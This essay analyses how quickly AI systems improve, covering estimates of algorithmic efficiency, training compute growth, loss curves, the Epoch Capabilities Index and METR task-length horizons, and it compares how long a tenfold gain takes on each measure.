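If algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in a decade, we should be able to find the inventions responsible. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. With all the changes combined, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

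The researchers then added published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested, including better data and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

They found a likely explanation by training transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. Part of a model's error is irreducible, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 2.4, with no further change to the algorithm.

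A second change, in how developers split compute between model size and training data, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute in small training runs and more in large ones.

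Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the training budget for 2023. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years.

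The evidence is much better for the direction of this effect than for its size. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold.

The rate of progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, identical except that each uses more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer it stays at a constant factor of two, which is zero growth. Zero may be too low, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over ordinary transformers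 also grows with compute.

Because training budgets have grown steadily, a chart of algorithmic progress by year would look the same whether new inventions kept arriving or two old ones helped more as training runs got larger.

### What the threefold figure contains

Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, concluding that the threefold figure is mostly an artifact of how researchers calculated it. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards, researchers using the same method would still have measured progress every year. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

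Byrnes puts other advances in separate categories. Methods for handling long documents are important but hard to express as a saving in compute. Fitting software to particular chips can save a lot of compute, but only up to a limit, because no chip can run faster than its top speed. Better data improves models' benchmark scores. Byrnes thinks reasoning and learning from human feedback give models new abilities that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture well.

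As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes roughly splits this into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from data. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Although the split is guesswork, the total saving is real and fits the finding that progress is slower at small scales.

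Several readers objected. One listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including Muon, an optimizer that roughly halves the compute needed. A member of the Gundlach team replied that both their paper and the one it examines only cover work through 2023. Another reader argued that training models to reason does count as efficiency, because a small model with such training can match a much larger one without it. That argument seems right for forecasts of what models can do, but it doesn't undermine Byrnes's point about the 2012–2023 estimate.

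How much of the progress comes from better data is harder to settle. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by combining older and newer training recipes with older and newer datasets. On a naive reading of their result, they write, better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

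The small contribution from data in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting doesn't refute this. Better training text may greatly improve answers to exam questions while barely improving log-perplexity on a fixed set of documents. Estimates based on benchmarks can therefore be higher than threefold even if model design isn't improving any faster.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, largely accepts the argument about scale. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls almost all existing estimates misleading, including his own, but still guesses that software progress, including data and post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Ho points out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is hard to believe if only the algorithms had changed.

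No study since then has narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that sources still disagree by an order of magnitude. Threefold a year remains a reasonable summary of past gains in pre-training. Tenfold a year is a reasonable guess for all algorithmic improvements combined, but the evidence for it is far weaker.

### Multiplying compute by efficiency

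Forecasters usually multiply these rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, and rounds this down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate even if hardware progress or investment growth changed.

Suppose developers adopt the transformer and then never improve their algorithms again, while training compute grows fivefold a year. Measured against the LSTM, efficiency still rises by a factor of 5^0.39, or 1.87, every year, so effective compute grows 9.4-fold a year. Measured against the first transformer, the same models show no change in efficiency, and effective compute grows fivefold a year. The 9.4-fold figure is correct as a measure of how much an LSTM's training compute would have to grow each year to match these models,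 but anyone who takes it as evidence of new inventions is counting the growth in compute twice.

The error becomes more serious when compute slows down. If training runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, as fast as the computing power of chips sold, the result would depend on whether efficiency follows the calendar or compute:

| Annual growth | Compute grows 5× | Compute grows 2.5×, efficiency follows the calendar | Compute grows 2.5×, efficiency follows compute |
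|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Efficiency against the LSTM (A) | 1.87× | 1.87× | 1.43× |
| Effective compute (A × C) | 9.4× | 4.7× | 3.6× |

The drop could be even larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which effective compute equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the quality of algorithms and C is the amount of compute, so better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If A and C both start at 1 and compute stops growing at 10, effective compute can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become.

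Forethought's comparison is closer to the historical record, though it uses the first version of the Gundlach paper, which had higher figures. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the switch to the transformer.

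Less compute would also make new algorithms harder to find. A method that helps only in large runs can look useless in small experiments, so researchers may drop it before testing it at a large scale.

Byrnes describes another form of double counting. A company buys more chips, and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the chips run at 40% of their top speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then bring them back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but anyone who estimates its training compute by assuming that all the chips run at 60% of top speed has already counted that gain.

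Some progress probably doesn't depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI's newsletter noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. A slowdown in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. A forecast that lowers the growth of compute but keeps the threefold rate will be too high, though no one has yet measured by how much in models of current size.

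## How long a tenfold gain takes

These rates amount to roughly a tenfold gain every two years, or growth by a factor of √10 (3.16) each year. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make this claim about time horizons in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated chance of success. For an 80% chance, the researchers fit a doubling time of about seven months to models from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, or a tenfold gain in 23 months.

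The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends the same trend, starting from tasks of about 30 minutes. One tenfold gain raises that to five hours, and a second raises it to 50 hours, or about six working days. This matches the report's projection of tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

O'Neill and colleagues claim more than their data support when they write that AI systems become over three times more capable each year. Task length has a true zero, so one task can be ten times as long as another. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that we have no such scale for capability itself. It compares the problem to temperature in degrees Celsius, where differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but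 we can't use that rate to calculate how long a tenfold gain in capability takes.

The researchers also caution that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% chance of success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by about three years at a seven-month doubling time, but it would not change how long a tenfold gain takes. Naam finds that the gap is widening, however, so a tenfold gain on real research work takes longer than the extrapolations imply.

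### Tenfold times for different quantities

| Quantity | Growth per year | Tenfold time (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 15× | 10 | 8–13 |
| Time horizon, models since 2023 | 6.9× | 14 | 12–18 |
| Training compute | 5× | 17 | 15–20 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 22 | – |
| Time horizon, models since 2019 | 3.3× | 23 | 18–24 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 25 | 15–40 |
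| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 30 | – |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 69 | – |

The ranges assume that training compute grows four- to sixfold a year and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. The ranges for time horizons apply to a 50% chance of success. They come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update by METR, the nonprofit that developed the measure. METR's exact doubling time for the whole period is 196 days, which gives a tenfold time of 21 months. Rounding the doubling time up to seven months gives 23 months.

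Two years for a tenfold gain is therefore about right for time horizons since 2019, algorithmic efficiency and the cost of training. Training compute grows faster than that, and effective compute grows much faster, at 15-fold a year or 225-fold in two years. Chips improve more slowly. O'Neill and colleagues themselves include a much faster series, in which the smallest model able to solve a difficult task halves in size every three months, a tenfold reduction in ten months.

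The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. Tadepalli cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for a fixed level of performance, or a tenfold drop every 4 to 13 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) contrasts a 280-fold price cut over two years with an early measurement that image classifiers doubled in efficiency every 16 months. A tenfold gain takes 10 months at the first rate and 53 at the second, so a claim of tenfold progress means little without specifying what was measured.

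### Faster and slower cases

The last column below shows how much effective compute would grow in the two years that the claim allows for a factor of ten.

| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Tenfold time (months) | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6× | 6× | 8 | 1,300× |
| Central | 5× | 3× | 10 | 225× |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 3× | 12 | 117× |
| Low | 4× | 2× | 13 | 64× |
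| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3× | 14 | 56× |
| The same, and algorithms slow in proportion | 2.5× | 1.87× | 18 | 22× |
| The same, and algorithms gain 30% a year | 2.5× | 1.3× | 23 | 11× |

Most of the spread between the low and high cases comes from uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress. If the errors in the two rates are independent, both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Accounting for this narrows the range only slightly, from 8–13 months to 8–12 months.

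In the slower cases, growth in training compute slows because runs may stop getting longer and developers may be unable to take a larger share of the world's chips. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, a tenfold gain would take 14 months.

That case is probably too fast, because some algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs. If algorithmic progress slowed by the same proportion as compute on a logarithmic scale, it would fall to 1.87-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 18 months. The final row uses Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year for improvements to the core algorithm alone. Effective compute therefore fits the two-year claim only if training compute slows to the pace of chip sales and algorithms improve by less than about 1.3-fold a year.

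Existing AI abilities would keep getting cheaper to run even if investment stopped growing. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that running costs fall fourfold each year, or tenfold in 20 months, based on hardware improving 1.5-fold and algorithms threefold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

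As *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* explains, a fixed yearly budget adds the same amount of compute every year if efficiency doesn't improve. Total compute then grows linearly rather than exponentially. A developer that accumulates one unit in the first year needs nine more years to reach ten units and another 90 to reach 100.

### The size and spacing of model generations

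Model generations are no steadier a measure than months. OpenAI has the longest numbered series, and its steps differ greatly in both size and timing.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of previous model | Months since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | – | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 160× | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70× | 34 |
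| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | 3–10× | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Below 1× | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | More than 4.5× | 13 |

All of these figures are estimates. The lower one for GPT-4.5 is Epoch AI's low-precision estimate, and the higher one assumes the tenfold jump that OpenAI's chief system architect described. The Astra figure also comes from Epoch AI's database, via the data publisher Our World in Data, and is the highest for any model there.

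The steps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both fairly close to the conventional 100-fold increase in compute, but the second took more than twice as long. Based on these two steps, the time it takes compute to grow tenfold rose from 7 months to 18.

GPT-5 got a new version number even though it used less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI explains this with a rough example. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, say $200 million and $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, they could reach similar performance by spending the same $2 million on post-training and only $20 million on pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding.

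Other developers made similar choices. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth each year would have multiplied training compute by 56 over that period. The fivefold rate describes the largest training runs, and for much of this period those runs didn't produce the best models.

Astra did come from a much larger training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pre-training along with reinforcement learning and alignment research. Astra's estimated training compute is 45 times GPT-4's, 42 months later, so OpenAI's flagships since GPT-4 have taken an average of 25 months per tenfold increase. The two-year claim fits their training compute quite well. If each whole number still meant a factor of 100, Astra would be GPT-4.8, and a model called GPT-6 would need about 220 times as much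 compute as Astra used. Astra falls slightly short even of the 10²⁷ FLOP that Transformer calculated for a GPT-5 on the old trend.

Before GPT-5 came out, the blog Astral Codex Ten assumed that each generation cost about 30 times as much to train as the last. From a very unreliable estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5, it projected $75 billion for GPT-6, but warned that this would be wrong if OpenAI gave the name to a model less than a full generation ahead. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. At the same price per operation, Astra would have cost about $1 billion.

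The recent steps look larger when better algorithms are counted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 used 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute as GPT-2, a tenfold gain every 8 to 10 months. The paper multiplies the growth in training compute by a threefold algorithmic gain each year. The same method gives a gain of about 2,000-fold from GPT-4 to Astra, or tenfold every 13 months, and about 1,500-fold for the single step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI's last two whole-number version steps together therefore represent about one generation of the earlier size, although this calculation leaves out most of the gains from post-training.

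### How few tenfold steps there have been

Frontier training compute has grown 10,000-fold since 2020, but that is only four tenfold steps, which is a small sample to extrapolate from. If each step had the same unknown chance of arriving on time, and all four did, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives the next step a 5 in 6 chance of doing so. The chance of four more in a row is only 5 in 9. These odds are probably too high, because the steps weren't independent. A small group of companies took them, mostly by spending more money, and a loss of confidence among investors could stop all of those companies at once.

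The fitted rate also depends on the dates. All the rows below concern training compute.

| Period | Models compared | Tenfold time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s to 2023 | The Perceptron to GPT-4 | 40 |
| 2010 to 2026 | Notable models | 19 |
| 2012 to 2018 | Largest training runs | 13 |
| 2020 to 2026 | Frontier language models | 17 |
| March 2023 to February 2025 | GPT-4 to Grok-3 | 17 |
| February 2025 to September 2026 | Grok-3 to GPT-6 Astra | 60 |

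The longest period starts with the Perceptron, an early neural network that took about 700,000 operations to train, according to TIME. Extrapolating from a short period can mislead. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018 but roughly 10,000-fold in the six years after 2020, so a forecast based on the first period would have been about 30 times too high.

Growth may have slowed again in the most recent period. The highest estimate in the database only doubled in 18 months, whereas fivefold annual growth would have raised it 12-fold. But Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The outside estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview would shorten the tenfold time since Grok-3 to about 30 months. Two or three models are too few to show that the trend has changed, but they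 are a reason not to assume that a tenfold gain still takes 17 months.

Time horizons have moved in the opposite direction. METR's doubling time falls from 196 days for the whole period to 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The corresponding tenfold times are 21, 14 and 10 months. Part of the change comes from the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, the tenfold time since 2023 was 18 months rather than 14. The newer set made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The faster rates also depend on the most capable models, whose capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

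Something that has only just started growing can also have a high growth rate. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training began at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up after eight months, and every increase after that would cost as much as expanding the whole training run. Epoch AI concluded that this pace probably couldn't last much more than a year. The rapid growth in time horizons since 2024 may partly reflect this one-time expansion. If so, the 21-month figure is a safer guide to the long run than the 10-month one.

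### The comparison with Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known example of lasting exponential growth, is the observation, dating from 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 6.6 years, more than three times as long as the two years claimed for AI. Computing power per dollar has grown a little faster, multiplying by about 1.5 each year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI*.

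Moore's law shows that a technology can improve exponentially for decades, despite repeated predictions that it would stop. It is weaker evidence that AI will do the same, because Moore's law is famous for having lasted and forecasters seldom mention trends that ended early. Its six decades also contain only about nine tenfold gains, while the training compute of notable models has grown tenfold ten times since 2010. AI's trend is therefore much shorter in years but about as long in tenfold gains. The number of gains matters more if trends end because each gain needs much more money, power and equipment than the last. That seems the more relevant limit for training compute, because chips and power stations have to grow with it.

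Moore's law made each transistor cheaper, whereas most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $500 million to train. If the cost of the largest training run rose tenfold every 22 months from there, it would reach $5 billion in spring 2027, $50 billion in early 2029 and $500 billion at the start of 2031. If budgets stopped growing at any of those points, better chips alone would take nearly six years to deliver the next tenfold increase in training compute.

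## What a tenfold gain buys in capability

The central estimate is that effective compute grows tenfold in about ten months, but effective compute measures only what developers put into a model. Forecasters mostly use three measures of the resulting capability. With each tenfold gain, a model's error in predicting text falls by a shrinking amount, its combined score on many benchmarks rises by a roughly constant amount, and the length of task it can complete grows severalfold. Progress can therefore look slowing, steady or explosive, depending on the measure used.

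### Prediction error

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. Developers give a model text it wasn't trained on and record the probability it assigns to each correct next token. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. If a model assigns three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average is 0.77.

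The loss depends on compute through a power law. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of a transformer's error that training can remove shrank in proportion to C^−0.093. Written with effective compute E, the loss is

L = L₀ + B × E^−0.093

where L₀ is the irreducible error and B is a constant. A tenfold gain in E multiplies the reducible part by 10^−0.093, or 0.81. If the reducible part starts at 1.00, four tenfold gains in a row remove 0.19, 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10. The first of them takes nine extra units of compute and the fourth takes 9,000.

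AI companies rarely publish their models' loss, but OpenAI did in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models on loss. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

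| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

GPT-4, which often made mistakes in school mathematics, had a loss 0.15 higher than that of a model that advanced the field of mathematics. Nobody could have predicted that difference in ability from the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

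### The steeper decline in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss series, leaving out an internal model. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one.

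The ratio could be anywhere from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Much of the ratio comes from how flat the earlier line is. The loss fell by 0.08 in at most 15 months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So the "slow" rate of 0.022 a year averages a fairly quick fall and a long plateau.

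Anthropic published its own curve in December. Its models' loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. OpenAI may simply have been catching up, since it had failed to scale up pre-training for the previous two years, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026).

The ratio also doesn't mean that growth in effective compute rose sevenfold, because the same fall in loss takes more compute when less reducible error remains. The table below starts from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and gives the growth in effective compute that would produce each fall within a year. L₀ for OpenAI's test data is unknown, so the table uses three guesses.

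| Irreducible loss (L₀) | Fall of 0.022 | Fall of 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× | 8× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 24× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 170× |

The increase is seven- to ninefold in every row when measured in orders of magnitude per year, but the recent growth factor could be 8 or 170 a year. The exponent adds more uncertainty because it comes from very small models trained on other text. The middle column is more informative. For most of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's base models (models that have only been pre-trained) improved far more slowly than 15-fold annual growth in effective compute would imply.

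The test data may also be unreliable. It is a small sample from OpenAI's own codebase, and recent models train more heavily on code. With GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. This changes the average error per token, and the published figures may not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as possible but doubtful.

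The choice of code may matter less than it seems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models (models anyone can download) on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and got much the same results with all three.

### What the loss leaves out

A larger problem is that loss measures only pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports the same pattern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but says large-scale reinforcement learning barely changed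 loss.

Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve without a lower base-model loss. He predicted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's release date and the loss of its base model. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

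About half of the progress in these models therefore did not show up in the loss. Ivanov isn't sure that this result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests that this share was at least as large for those models during the early growth of reasoning training.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure the finished model, including its post-training, but a single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. Most models score near zero on a hard new test, and within a few years the best score near 100%. To follow progress for longer, the ECI places models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method, which assumes that

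score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On the researchers' original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Two hypothetical benchmarks, both with a slope of 2, show how the same gap can look different:

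| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 1) | 77% | 96% |
| Hard (difficulty 3) | 6% | 33% |

GPT-5 scores 19 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on one test and 27 higher on the other, but on both its odds of success, p / (1 − p), are about eight times GPT-4's. On a given benchmark, index increases of the same size multiply the odds by the same factor.

Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer results. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones.

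Many scales would fit equally well, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses larger numbers, but its zero point and the size of a point are just as arbitrary.

### Fourteen points a year

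The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also found that growth had nearly doubled, but it dated the change to April 2024, before those models came out, which shows that a fitted trend break gives only a rough date for a real event.

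The estimates for single models are also imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about six months of progress.

The frontier trend also follows whichever company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025. An industry-wide average could hide both changes or combine them into one.

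A straight line on the index doesn't mean that AI is improving at a constant speed in any practical sense. Gaining 14 points every year multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor each year, so the odds grow exponentially. Benchmarks can rank models fairly well, but the odds of success on them don't measure usefulness. *General capability* points out that on some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, the first few successes would be transformative and a higher success rate would add little.

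The index also depends on what people choose to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of the four metrics it examined. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Companies also specialize within the index. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, than their overall scores predict, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

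Neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Three METR researchers suggested a possible reason in a note of 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays the same. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use to different degrees over time. If this explanation is right, reasoning contributed most of the gains while the loss was flat, and then contributed less once pre-training improved. If reasoning had kept contributing as much, the indices should have risen faster in 2026. Techkoll notes that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

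### Task length

The time horizon is easier to picture than loss or an index. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's version "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. One way to write the curve is

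p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If β is 1, the odds of success are h / t. A model with an eight-hour horizon has even odds on an eight-hour task and odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, on a two-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

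The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because different people could do them separately.

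METR fitted exponential curves to estimate that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. In the data for its 2025 paper, an exponential curve fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

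### Converting compute into capability

We can link the three measures to estimate what a tenfold gain buys. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found that

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-5 the formula gives three hours. METR measured about 2.3 hours with its original tasks and 3.6 with the newer set.

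The researchers found that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. A tenfold gain therefore adds 0.168 × 2.303, or 0.39 units of capability, and multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.39), or about four. The error column uses the power law from Gundlach and colleagues.

| Gain in effective compute | Reducible prediction error | Capability | Time horizon |
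|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 19% lower | +0.39 | 4× |
| 100× | 35% lower | +0.77 | 17× |
| 1,000× | 47% lower | +1.16 | 72× |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, which by this conversion means GPT-5 had about 500 times GPT-4's effective compute. Most of that increase must have come from better methods, since GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

These figures are rough because each column comes from a fitted curve. The benefit of compute alone varies enough between Llama generations that a tenfold gain could lengthen the time horizon anywhere from 2.3- to 6-fold. The central figure still roughly fits METR's measurements. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the conversion implies that time horizons grow about 5.4-fold a year, which is between the annual growth METR measured since 2019 (3.3-fold) and since 2023 (6.9-fold).

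### Running out of long tasks

The table's larger multiples exceed what anyone can currently measure. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. But METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimates the rest. The added tasks still narrowed the uncertainty. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, or about 12 hours.

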